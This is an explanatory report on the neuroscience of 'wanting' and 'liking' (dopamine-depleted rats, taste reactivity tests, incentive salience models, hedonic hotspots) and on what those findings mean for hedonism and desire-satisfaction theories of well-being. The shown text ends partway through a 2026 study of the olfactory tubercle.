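# Wanting, Liking and the Value of Pleasure: What the Neuroscience Means for Hedonism and Desire Theories of Well-being

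## What do hedonism and desire theories claim, and what did neuroscience put in doubt?

In philosophy, "well-being" means whatever makes a life go well for the person living it. Two leading theories explain it in psychological terms. Hedonists hold that pleasure is what benefits a person, and desire theorists hold that getting what one wants does. Since the late 1980s, neuroscientists studying reward have found evidence that the brain processes that make people and animals pursue something can operate independently of those that make them enjoy it.

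Suppose a man who has already had lunch passes an open bag of crisps in the office kitchen. He feels a strong urge to eat them, walks on, then comes back and finishes the bag. The crisps taste as they always do, but he barely enjoys them. The snack does him no harm, and he has forgotten it by evening. Was any part of this good for him? If so, was it the faint pleasure of eating, or getting what he craved?

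The question is what was good for him in itself, apart from its consequences. Heathwood (2016), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, illustrates this distinction with someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it would be bad for him overall, because the illness would frustrate many of his later desires, such as going on a hike. Heathwood argues that eating the pie may still be good for him in itself. The crisps example is simpler because eating them has no such later effects.

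### The theories of well-being

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only displeasure is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) counts all joy and gladness as pleasure, so a quiet good mood is included as well as a sweet taste. To judge how good the crisps were for the man, a hedonist adds up the pleasure of eating them and subtracts anything unpleasant, perhaps including the discomfort of the craving. The result is small and could be negative.

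According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. Heathwood says most desire theorists would add that the stronger the desire, the more the person benefits if it is satisfied and the more they lose if it is not. A desire is satisfied when the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied or ever learns of it. A mother who wants her son's ship to reach port gets what she wants when it docks, even if no message arrives for a week.

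Desire theorists usually count only desires for things for their own sake. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a ski trip. She has to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good when it falls. The man's craving does count, since he wants to eat the crisps and has no further aim. The simplest version of the theory therefore implies that eating them benefited him in proportion to the strength of his craving, while hedonism implies that he got almost no benefit from the same five minutes.

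Much of the theory's appeal comes from an idea Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, that what is valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if rational and aware. It is hard to believe that something benefits a person if she doesn't care about it and never will. But a thing may be compelling without being attractive. The man certainly found the crisps compelling, but it is less clear that he found them attractive.

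Objective-list theories hold that at least some things are good for people whatever their attitudes. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. A bag of crisps gives the man nothing like these, so he gained only if pleasure is also on the list. Findings about reward challenge these theories less, because most of the goods they list are neither pleasures nor satisfied desires.

All of these are claims about what is good for people. Psychological hedonism is a claim about motivation, namely that people ultimately pursue only pleasure and the avoidance of displeasure. Writers have called both this view and hedonism about well-being "hedonism", and the two are easy to confuse, but neither entails the other. People might pursue status and revenge for their own sake even if only pleasure did them any good, or pursue only pleasure even if friendship was what benefited them. Evidence that people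 strongly pursue things they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy is therefore a direct problem for psychological hedonism, but a hedonist about well-being can reply that such people are pursuing the wrong things.

### The simple picture of pleasure and desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "simple picture" on which pleasure is a single, uniform feature of momentary experience that is obviously good and therefore attracts whoever has it. A person can accept this picture without being a hedonist of either kind, but it makes both kinds tempting because one familiar feeling seems to explain why we value things and why we pursue them.

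If pleasure is what makes things attractive, it is natural to assume that we want things to the degree that we like them, and that we choose what we want most. Choice, desire and pleasure would then rise and fall together, so measuring any one of them would be enough to measure the others. A believer in this simple picture would say that the man expected a lot of pleasure from the crisps, wanted them accordingly and was disappointed. But the believer cannot easily explain a man who knows from a hundred earlier bags how little he will enjoy this one and still wants it as strongly as ever.

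Economists had a practical reason to treat strength of desire and pleasure as one quantity. Heathwood traces this history from A. C. Pigou, one of the first welfare economists, who accepted in 1920 that the elements of welfare are states of consciousness. Nobody could measure those states, so Pigou proposed to relate them to money indirectly. What someone will pay for a thing shows how strongly he desires it, and Pigou took the strength of the desire as evidence of the satisfaction the thing will bring. Later welfare economists dropped the mental states and came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual can only be "his own wants and his own preferences". This greatly changed the theory of value but made little difference to how economists measured welfare. As long as people want things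 in proportion to the pleasure they get from them, the price a person will pay for crisps is a correct measure on either Pigou's or Harsanyi's view of welfare.

Philosophers had their own reasons for linking pleasure to desire. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, could not find a feeling common to all his pleasures. He proposed instead that pleasures are experiences that are desirable in themselves, as the person having them can apprehend at the time. Some later philosophers defined a pleasure as an experience that the person wants to be having. Heathwood points out that hedonism combined with that definition may amount to a desire theory. Other philosophers distinguished the two theories using cases such as the "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences she likes while she is out of touch with the world. But that case tests whether people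 want things besides experiences. It does not raise the possibility that someone might want something as ordinary as a snack without enjoying it, or enjoy it without wanting it.

By the middle of the twentieth century, most philosophers, psychologists and economists had rejected the simple picture in its nineteenth-century form. Laboratory researchers went on assuming for longer that desire is proportional to pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, recall that when a drug changed how hard an animal worked for food, or how much it ate, researchers in the 1980s took this to reflect a matching change in how much the animal enjoyed the food.

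The assumption is also supported by an evolutionary argument, and Rolls (2025) still defends a modern form of the argument in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. Genes that specify a goal must make an animal work to reach it and must also produce an emotional state when the animal gets it. It is more efficient for one specification of the goal to do both, so Rolls treats the separation of pursuit and enjoyment as only apparent. His argument is a good reason to expect the two to go together usually, but a weaker reason to think they always do, since two effects with a common origin can still depend on different mechanisms and fail separately.

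### "Wanting", "liking" and cognitive desire

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, at first held the ordinary view that liking and wanting necessarily go together. Berridge (2018) writes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues believed this until the late 1980s. They changed their minds after finding that rats that had lost nearly all of the chemical messenger dopamine stopped seeking food but still reacted to sugar as if it tasted good. Berridge and Robinson named the two processes "wanting" and "liking", using quotation marks to distinguish them from the everyday words.

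The quotation marks show that the word has a narrower meaning than usual. Dayan (2022), who works outside the Michigan group, explains in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* that they distinguish more precise quantities from the vaguer everyday meanings and from what people report when asked.

"Liking" is the immediate positive reaction to a reward, which researchers measure through behaviour or brain response. The standard measure is facial reactions. Newborn babies relax and lick their lips when given something sweet, and gape and turn away when given something bitter. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar movements. Berridge holds that such a reaction can occur with or without a conscious feeling of pleasure, so a hedonist cannot assume that "liking" in quotation marks means pleasure.

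"Wanting", technically called incentive salience, is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on a person or animal. It depends largely on dopamine. It tends to come in pulses, when the person meets a cue or vividly imagines the reward, and it makes the cue itself hard to ignore. Its strength depends partly on the state of the brain at that moment, so stress, excitement or a relevant appetite can raise it. Berridge reports that in rats with artificially high dopamine, surges of "wanting" fade within a minute or so after the cue disappears, although the dopamine stays high. The man in the office kitchen felt the pull when he saw the bag, and he could feel it without judging that eating crisps was a good idea.

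Cognitive desire, the third item, is what people usually mean by wanting something. A person with a cognitive desire represents an outcome, expects it to be good and can normally say what it is. Wanting to finish a degree is a clear case. Cognitive desires draw on memory and on beliefs about which actions lead where. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) attributes them largely to circuits in the cortex, whereas "wanting" depends more on structures beneath the cortex. Cognitive desire appears in this report without quotation marks.

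The two kinds of wanting usually work together, with "wanting" adding urgency to a goal the person already has, but they can conflict. Berridge and Robinson give the example of a recovering addict who sincerely desires to stay off a drug, meets a cue for it, "wants" it and relapses. They add that such "wanting" can persist for years in someone who does not expect the drug to be very pleasant. A bad forecast of pleasure, the explanation suggested for the crisps, cannot explain this case.

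Few people noticed the gap between "wanting" and "liking" in daily life because the two rise and fall together at most meals. Hunger makes food both more "wanted" and more "liked", and thirst does the same for water. Someone who considered only ordinary eating and drinking could reasonably think they were the same process.

Reward also involves learning, by which Berridge and colleagues mean the associations and beliefs that allow an animal to predict a reward. Their experiments suggest that a cue can predict a reward without being "wanted". They slid a lever through the wall of a cage shortly before food arrived. Some rats learned to rush to the lever and sniff, nibble and even bite it, as if trying to eat it. Others learned to go straight to the food tray. The lever predicted food equally well for all of them, but only some were drawn to the lever itself. Likewise, a man can know exactly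 what a bag of crisps contains and feel no pull towards it. If he does reach for it, an onlooker cannot tell from the movement alone whether he is acting on a forecast of pleasure, a burst of "wanting" or a considered decision. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer what is good for people from their choices.

Researchers differ somewhat on how well established the distinction between "wanting" and "liking" is. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, judge that neuroscientists who study emotion have mostly given up the idea that dopamine causes pleasure, though they quote prominent addiction researchers who still write as if it did. Robinson and Berridge are assessing their own theory, but Dayan's work lends the distinction some support, since he starts from it and tries to explain how it could be useful to an animal. The theory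 of addiction that Robinson and Berridge built on the distinction is more sharply disputed. Critics doubt that it covers opioids, and Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, concede that the human evidence on opioids and dopamine is scant and somewhat contradictory. One could reject their account of opioids such as heroin and still accept that people sometimes "want" what they do not "like".

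### How a brain finding can bear on a theory of value

No experiment can show that pleasure, or getting what one wants, is good for people. But hedonism relies on the term "pleasure" and desire theories on the term "desire", and research can show whether each term refers to one thing, several things or nothing. If "pleasure" turned out to cover several biological kinds, a possibility the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already allows for, hedonists would have to say which they meant or revise the concept.

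Desire theorists face the same demand, as a change to the crisps example shows. Suppose the man had resolved that morning to stop snacking. In the kitchen he has a cognitive desire to leave the bag alone, but he also "wants" the crisps. If both states count as desires, eating the crisps both benefits and harms him, and the balance depends on which desire was stronger. If only the cognitive desire counts, eating them only harms him. The rule that stronger desires matter more does not settle the question, because the strength of a "want" and the strength of a cognitive desire may not be the same kind of strength.

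## Which experiments separate wanting from liking?

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. Some rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. Olds and many others concluded that the current gave the rats pleasure, and people began to speak of "pleasure centres" in the brain. A lever press shows only that an animal will work for something. But on the simple picture, animals would work for whatever they enjoyed, so researchers needed no separate measure of enjoyment.

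The psychiatrist Robert Heath later tried similar stimulation in people. One of them, a young man known as B-19, pressed his button more than a thousand times in a session and protested when Heath's team disconnected it. Heath believed that B-19 felt intense pleasure. Kent Berridge and other later readers of the case noticed that little in the reports pointed to enjoyment. B-19 became sexually aroused and wanted to press again, but nobody recorded him exclaiming at how good it felt. The number of presses therefore can't show whether he enjoyed the stimulation or only wanted more of it.

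### Dopamine as the pleasure chemical

By the early 1980s the debate had moved from electrodes to dopamine. Dopamine neurons run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum, two regions deep in the forebrain, and food, sex and addictive drugs all activate them. Drugs that block dopamine receptors make animals work less for food, and clumsy movement alone does not explain this effect. The neuroscientist Roy Wise inferred that these drugs take the pleasure out of food. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, quote his claim that under the drugs all of life's pleasures "lose their ability to arouse the animal". Researchers called this the anhedonia hypothesis (anhedonia is a loss of pleasure or interest). Wise eventually withdrew it, but by then journalists were calling dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical, and many neuroscientists agreed.

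If dopamine produces the pleasure of eating, a rat without dopamine should enjoy sugar less, or not at all. Testing this requires a measure of enjoyment that does not depend on how hard the rat tries to get the sugar.

### The taste reactivity test

In the taste reactivity test, researchers drip a solution into a rat's mouth through a thin implanted tube. Berridge and Robinson gave each rat one millilitre over a minute and filmed its face in a mirror under a transparent floor. They then reviewed the video in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame, and counted particular movements.

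Berridge and Robinson scored paw licks and two kinds of tongue protrusion, rhythmic and sideways, as positive because sweet tastes produce them. A recent study that uses the same test, *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, adds that rhythmic protrusions are the typical response to sweetness, while very palatable sweet tastes can also produce longer bouts of sideways protrusions and even paw licking. Bitter quinine makes a rat gape, rub its chin, wash its face, flail its forelimbs or move about the chamber, and Berridge and Robinson scored all of these as aversive. They treated rhythmic mouth movements and passive dribbling as neutral because neither is a reliable sign of whether the rat accepts the taste. They also treated rapid alternation between face washing and paw licking as neutral, since rats normally groom this way.

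Some of these movements come singly and others in long bouts, so Berridge and Robinson counted each gape as one event but counted rhythmic tongue protrusions in two-second blocks and paw licks in five-second blocks. Otherwise the most frequent movement would have dominated the score.

The rat does not have to approach the solution, choose it or work for it, so the test works even on a rat that would starve with food in front of it. The movements also appear to track how good the taste is to the animal. Morphine and tranquillisers such as diazepam make rats eat more and increase their positive reactions to sweet tastes. Damage to the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, can make rats react aversively even to sugar.

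Berridge and the psychologist Elliot Valenstein used the test on rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, where stimulation is rewarding in itself and also makes rats eat avidly. On the pleasure-centre view, the current should make food taste better. But the rats showed no more positive reactions while the current was on, and if anything they showed more aversive ones, so they seemed to like the food slightly less than before. This shows that stimulation can drive vigorous pursuit without improving the reaction to the thing pursued, though it does not tell us what B-19 felt.

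### Rats without dopamine

Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine will starve with food in front of them, although they can still walk, chew and swallow, so researchers have to feed them through a tube. The rats that changed Berridge's mind in the late 1980s had lost only 85 per cent of their dopamine on average, and nobody had measured how much remained in the nucleus accumbens, so they might still have had enough for pleasure.

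In their 1998 study, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, and analysed only the 12 that refused all food throughout the tests. On average, these 12 had lost 90 per cent of their dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 per cent in the accumbens. Eight had lost more than 98 per cent in the neostriatum, and only three had lost more than 99 per cent in both regions. Summaries of this work usually put the loss at 98 or 99 per cent, which is true of only some of these rats.

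The 12 rats made as many positive reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and they made more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The eight with the heaviest neostriatal loss made more positive reactions than the healthy rats, averaging 5.9 against 3.3, though the three with the most complete loss showed no such increase. All the groups reacted to quinine with the usual gapes and flails.

A sceptic could reply that the reactions were only reflexes. If researchers disconnect a rat's forebrain from its brainstem, the rat still licks at sugar and gapes at quinine, but it can no longer learn to gape at a sweet taste that has made it ill, because that learning depends on the forebrain. The rats that lost dopamine might likewise have kept their facial reactions without feeling any pleasure.

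Berridge and Robinson tested this by giving dopamine-depleted rats a new sweet drink and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill. At first the rats reacted positively to the drink. After three pairings they gaped and shook their heads, as healthy rats did. One of the three most depleted rats also kept making positive reactions, but all three showed many more aversive ones. The forebrain was therefore still adjusting the response to the taste. The result also counts against the idea that the rats ignored food because they could no longer learn about rewards, though it shows only that they could learn to dislike a taste. Berridge and Robinson left open whether they could learn to like one.

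A further experiment tested whether the reactions could increase. Diazepam raised positive reactions to sugar in both depleted and healthy rats. In the three most depleted rats, the average rose from 4.7 to 14.3, but with so few animals, the change was not statistically significant.

Failing to find a difference in a group of only three rats is weak evidence that there is none. But the anhedonia hypothesis predicts a large loss of pleasure, and these rats had completely lost the will to eat. A comparable loss of enjoyment would have been hard to miss in three different tests. In one of those tests, the eight rats with the heaviest neostriatal loss reacted more positively to sugar than healthy rats did.

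The more serious challenge comes from researchers who measure enjoyment differently. A rat drinking sugar water from a spout licks in bursts, which get shorter if the sugar is diluted. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reviews studies in which drugs that block one family of dopamine receptors also shortened the bursts, as if the sugar had been diluted. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* replies that a rat has to approach the spout and keep drinking, so its licking depends on motivation as well as enjoyment. A drug that reduced only "wanting" could therefore shorten the bursts.

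That reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on one test. *Reward without Dopamine* provides some independent support. Cannon and Palmiter (2003) measured licking in mice that cannot make dopamine and found that they still preferred sugar to water. This preference does not prove that the mice enjoyed sugar as much as other mice do, but it is further evidence that an animal can respond to sweetness as a reward without dopamine.

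### Animals with extra dopamine

If dopamine drives pursuit, more of it should increase pursuit without changing the reaction to sugar. In *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, Wyvell and Berridge (2000) taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and, separately, that a 30-second light meant free sugar. They then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens and measured how much the rats pressed the lever when the light came on.

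The light made the rats press during this test even though pressing brought them no sugar. They could not have been responding to an unusually good pellet, because they received none during the test. Nor was the pressing a habit set off by the light, because they had never pressed with the light on before. Amphetamine made them press more when the light was on, but it did not increase their "liking" reactions to sugar.

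A genetic experiment supports the same conclusion. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a tenth of the normal amount of the protein that clears dopamine away after its release, which left them with 70 per cent more dopamine between their neurons. They left the start box of a runway sooner than ordinary mice, paused less on the way to a sweet reward and were harder to distract, but they made no more positive reactions to the taste of sugar. The mutants also needed fewer trials to learn the task, so some of their speed may reflect better learning. The amphetamine experiment largely avoids this problem.

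Animals that lose dopamine stop pursuing food but still "like" it, and extra dopamine makes animals pursue food more without increasing their "liking". The dopamine-loss experiments would be much weaker evidence on their own, since a damaged animal may fail to eat for many reasons. Opioid drugs, unlike dopamine drugs, increase both eating and "liking" when injected into certain small sites in the brain.

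### How a bodily state can change the pull of a cue

These results leave open what sets the strength of a "want" at a given moment. One answer is that it is simply what the animal has learned. In standard theories of learning, a cue acquires a value, *V*, which is the total reward that the animal can expect after it, with later rewards counting for less:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here each *r* is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how steeply the animal discounts later rewards. The animal improves its estimate through reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward it receives and the reward it expected. A reward that is better than expected raises *V*, and a worse one lowers it. Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons carry this error signal.

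An account that relies on stored values has trouble explaining how sudden changes in the body affect an animal's response to a cue. A stored value can change only after the animal has experienced new consequences, but a cue for food is more exciting to a hungry animal than to a full one. Berridge credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with the idea that an animal's current state combines with what it has learned about a cue.

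Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, added a factor κ (kappa) for the animal's bodily state. It equals 1 when the state is the same as during learning, rises above 1 with appetite and falls below 1 when the animal is full. In the simplest case, the cue's pull is its learned value, V, multiplied by κ. If a cue has a learned value of 1.3 and hunger doubles κ from 1 to 2, its pull immediately becomes 2.6, without new learning. The stored value stays at 1.3, so the animal's expectation of the reward need not change.

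Multiplying by a positive number cannot make a repulsive cue attractive, so Zhang and colleagues used V + log κ for such cases instead. In their illustration, the value of a cue for something nasty falls towards −1.3 over repeated pairings and reaches about −1.25 after ten. Using natural logarithms, the two rules change that value as follows.

| κ | V × κ | V + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
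| 2 | −2.51 | −0.56 |
| 4 | −5.01 | +0.13 |
| 5 | −6.27 | +0.36 |

If appetite multiplied the cue's negative value, a stronger appetite would only make the cue more repulsive, whereas adding to that value moves it above zero. Zhang and colleagues considered letting κ be negative, but this would also reverse the order of the options, so the most disgusting of three salt solutions would become the animal's favourite. Addition preserves the order, so the least disgusting solution remains the best.

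Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested the idea directly. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the earlier work.) They put rats in a chamber where a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of water into the rat's mouth that was about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

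After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with drugs that mimic the signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They had not yet tasted the salt in their new condition, and had found every earlier taste disgusting. Their response to the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, when their sodium levels were back to normal, most of their attraction to the salt lever had gone.

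A stored value that changes only with experience cannot explain the rats' approach to the lever. In the model, the lever's stored value was still negative, but a large κ for salt raised its pull above zero. The approach is also hard to explain as the pursuit of remembered pleasure, since the rats had no pleasant memory of that taste.

The salt experiment separates "wanting" from past learning better than it separates "wanting" from "liking". More than 80 per cent of the rats made positive facial reactions towards the end of the salt lever's appearance, before any salt reached their mouths. When the researchers later gave them the salt water, they reacted to it as something pleasant. The change in their bodies had altered "liking" along with "wanting", and it may have altered what they expected as well, so the experiment does not establish that the rats "wanted" something they expected to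 dislike.

Dopamine's role here is also in some doubt. Robinson and Berridge found increased activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons when salt-deprived rats encountered the cue. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not reduce salt appetite, though it affected how much water the animals drank. The two findings are compatible, because the second experiment measured appetite for salt itself, not attraction to a cue. Still, increased activity in these regions does not prove that the rats' attraction to the cue depends on dopamine there.

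Zhang and colleagues describe another experiment that separates "wanting" more clearly from both expectation and "liking". Rats learned that one sound came before a second, which came before sugar. In the full version of the model, κ multiplies only the reward that comes immediately after a cue. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the first cue's pull is 0.9 and the second's is κ. Raising κ from 1 to 4 therefore leaves the first cue's pull at 0.9 and increases the second's to 4.

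The researchers raised κ by giving some rats repeated large doses of amphetamine and waiting a month. This produces sensitization, a lasting increase in the brain's response to a drug or its cues. They also tested rats under a fresh dose of the drug. In both cases, neurons in the ventral pallidum fired more to the second cue in particular. If the treatment had strengthened the rats' expectation of sugar, the response to the first cue should have grown most, because that cue was the earliest sign of sugar. If it had made sugar more enjoyable, the response to the sugar itself should have grown.

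A weakness of the model is that nobody measures κ independently. Zhang and colleagues choose between multiplying and adding according to the situation, and they allow a separate κ for each appetite. With this much freedom, the equation can fit a change of almost any size after the fact. The model's firmer prediction is that a cue can gain or lose its pull before the animal learns anything new, and the salt experiment supports this.

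### Evidence from people

Unlike rats, people can say what they want and what they enjoy. In their review of 30 years of work on addiction, Robinson and Berridge cite several studies in which lowering dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they said they liked them. They also note that patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still give normal ratings to sweet tastes.

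Other human evidence is less clear. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) tried to make human experiments more like the animal ones. They gave 131 healthy volunteers amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, or a placebo. The rewards were chocolate milk and gentle strokes on the forearm. On each trial, the volunteers rated how much they wanted the reward and squeezed a handgrip to improve their chance of getting it. Afterwards they rated how much they had liked it. Electrodes on the face recorded activity in the muscles used in smiling and frowning.

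Korb and colleagues expected amisulpride and naltrexone to reduce wanting, and only naltrexone to reduce liking, but neither drug changed ratings of either. Amisulpride reduced effort for food by about 7 per cent and naltrexone by about 8 per cent, but neither reduced effort for touch. During consumption, volunteers on placebo smiled more at rewards they liked more, while those on naltrexone smiled less at them. This difference would fit the idea that opioids support "liking", but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

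The amisulpride group offers some support for the distinction. These volunteers worked less for food but liked it as much as ever, roughly as one would expect from the rat studies. Their unchanged wanting ratings need not count against the theory, because asking someone "how much do you want this?" may bring out a cognitive desire, whereas the theory links dopamine to "wanting". But Robinson and Berridge count lower wanting ratings as support for their view, so they cannot also treat the ratings as irrelevant when they don't change.

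In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, the opioid blocker naltrexone lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted everyday goods other than food and drink, without changing their liking ratings. *Dopamine D2/3- and μ-opioid receptor antagonists reduce cue-induced responding and reward impulsivity* reports that blocking either dopamine or opioid receptors weakened the effect of reward cues on people's behaviour. These findings support a difference between wanting and liking, but not a neat division in which dopamine controls wanting and opioids control liking. The rat evidence never fully supported that division either, since opioids increase eating as well as "liking".

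In a 2016 review of methods used in humans, Pool and colleagues suggested that inconsistent measures might explain why experiments had produced contradictory results. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* describes two common approaches. Some researchers measure how hard people will work for a reward, and others ask them to rate how much they want to eat something right now. But someone might work hard because of "wanting", a considered desire or a wish to please the experimenter. Ratings of liking can also mislead if people give them before eating and report the pleasure they expect. Few human studies have a measure as direct as rats' facial reactions when they taste sugar.

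The clearest conflict with the animal findings comes from a 2019 music study in which Ferreri and colleagues gave people levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, or risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors. Levodopa raised listeners' reported pleasure and risperidone lowered it. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* takes the result to show that dopamine has a causal role in musical pleasure.

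One could reply that enjoying music involves a lot of anticipation. A listener waits for the chorus or for a chord to resolve, and dopamine might heighten that eagerness, which the listener then reports as pleasure. The same review mentions brain scans in which dopamine release in one part of the neostriatum was linked more to anticipating music, while release in the nucleus accumbens was linked more to hearing it. This weakens the reply, although people also anticipate while they listen. Risperidone also affects serotonin, so its effect may not be due to dopamine alone, but levodopa's effect is harder to explain this way.

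Berridge and Robinson listed drugs that raise dopamine and cause euphoria among the possible problems for their account. The rat experiments show that an animal can react normally to sugar with almost no dopamine, but they do not rule out that dopamine contributes to some pleasures. Current evidence suggests that it may contribute to complex human pleasures such as music.

### Do the two separate in ordinary life?

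Most of these experiments used toxins, electrodes, mutations or drugs, so someone could accept all of their results and still hold that wanting and liking diverge mainly under abnormal conditions. Rolls's account in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* fits this view well. Rolls defines motivation as the state of an animal acting to get an anticipated reward, and emotion as the state that follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. He derives both from the same specification of the goal, so on his account a healthy animal should generally enjoy what it worked for.

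The salt experiment gives Rolls some support, because it used a condition that wild animals face, and "wanting" and "liking" changed together. But researchers often have to damage or stimulate a system to find out whether it has separate parts. If "wanting" and "liking" were a single process, a toxin could not have removed one and left the other. Experiments of this kind, such as those on rats missing 99 per cent of their dopamine, cannot show how often the two separate in healthy people.

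Rolls also describes how a healthy animal can pursue something it no longer values. Early in training, a rat stops working for food once it is full. After long practice, working for food can become a habit that continues even when the rat is full. Rolls thinks such habits involve little emotion. The man who returns to the crisps in the office kitchen may therefore be acting out of habit, without any burst of "wanting". His case resembles that of the rats given amphetamine only if the bag makes him want the crisps in a way that habit doesn't explain. Habit didn't explain the rats' response to the light, because they had never pressed the lever in its presence before.

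## Does pleasure have a single basis in the brain?

Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine still react to sugar as if it tasted good, so these reactions must depend on something else. Berridge and his colleagues have looked for it by injecting tiny amounts of various drugs into rats' brains and recording where an injection changes the response to a taste. They have found several small sites, which they call hedonic hotspots, where the right drug increases "liking". Hedonists usually talk about pleasure as one thing, so it matters to them whether these sites belong to one system or to several that have little in common.

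### How researchers find a hotspot

Researchers implant thin tubes in a rat's brain, ending just above the area they want to test. Once the rat has recovered, they inject a fraction of a microlitre of a drug, wait about half an hour and run the taste reactivity test with sugar water. On a different day they give the same rat an injection without the drug. They then mark each rat's injection site on a map of the brain and colour it according to how much the drug changed the number of positive reactions. A hotspot is a cluster of sites where the drug sharply increases positive reactions, next to sites where it doesn't.

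The map also has to show how far the drug reached. To estimate this, researchers give other rats the same injection and count the nearby neurons that contain Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. The estimate is imperfect. According to *Controlling feeding behavior by chemical or gene-directed targeting in the brain*, the researchers who drew the early maps cautioned that the drug had not necessarily acted directly on the neurons containing Fos.

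*Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) estimates that each hotspot in rats is about one cubic millimetre in size. The one in the nucleus accumbens takes up only a tenth of that structure. Many hotspots have a neighbouring "coldspot", where the same opioid drug reduces "liking" instead of increasing it.

| Structure | Where stimulation increases "liking" | Where it reduces "liking" |
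|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens (medial shell) | Upper front quarter | Back half |
| Ventral pallidum | Back half | Front |
| Orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes | Inner front part | Outer back part |
| Insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain | Far back | Front |
| Brainstem | Near the parabrachial nucleus | – |
| Olfactory tubercle | Inner front part | Outer front part (tentative) |

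The two cortical hotspots were discovered fairly recently. *Opioid and orexin hedonic hotspots in rat orbitofrontal cortex and insula* describes the drug injections that established them. Morales and Berridge (2026) then stimulated neurons with light instead of drugs. They confirmed that a strip of cortex between the hotspots suppresses "liking", and found that stimulation could increase "wanting" across a wider area that included this strip.

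Most of this mapping comes from Berridge's own laboratory. *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, by a Zurich group (Marinescu et al.), provides some independent support. The study combined brain imaging in live animals with light stimulation, and it also found a hotspot at the front of the accumbens shell. But this hotspot is for feeding, which can increase without any increase in "liking".

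Whether stimulating a part of the brain increases "liking" depends on both the place and the chemical. Berridge and his colleagues found that drugs acting on any of three types of opioid receptor doubled positive reactions when injected into the accumbens hotspot. Extra dopamine there increased eating but not "liking". In the coldspot further back, the opioid drugs halved positive reactions to sugar, yet one of them still increased eating as much as it did in the hotspot.

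### A hotspot in the olfactory tubercle

The olfactory tubercle lies at the base of the forebrain, next to the nucleus accumbens, and receives signals about smells. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, published in March 2026, Koshi Murata and Berridge tested the tubercle's inner front (anteromedial) and outer front (anterolateral) parts. They used three drugs that act on different receptors. DAMGO stimulates the mu-opioid receptor, morphine's main target. Orexin-A is a natural brain chemical involved in hunger and arousal. Muscimol mimics GABA, a messenger that inhibits neurons.

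Each rat received all three drugs and a drug-free injection, on separate days. Twenty-five minutes after each injection, Murata and Berridge gave the rat a 1 per cent sugar solution, which was weak enough that its reaction could still increase. In the 13 rats with tubes in the anteromedial part, DAMGO raised the number of positive reactions to 173 per cent of the drug-free level, orexin to 183 per cent and muscimol to 198 per cent. None of the drugs increased positive reactions in the 12 rats with tubes in the anterolateral part, and DAMGO reduced them to 61 per cent.

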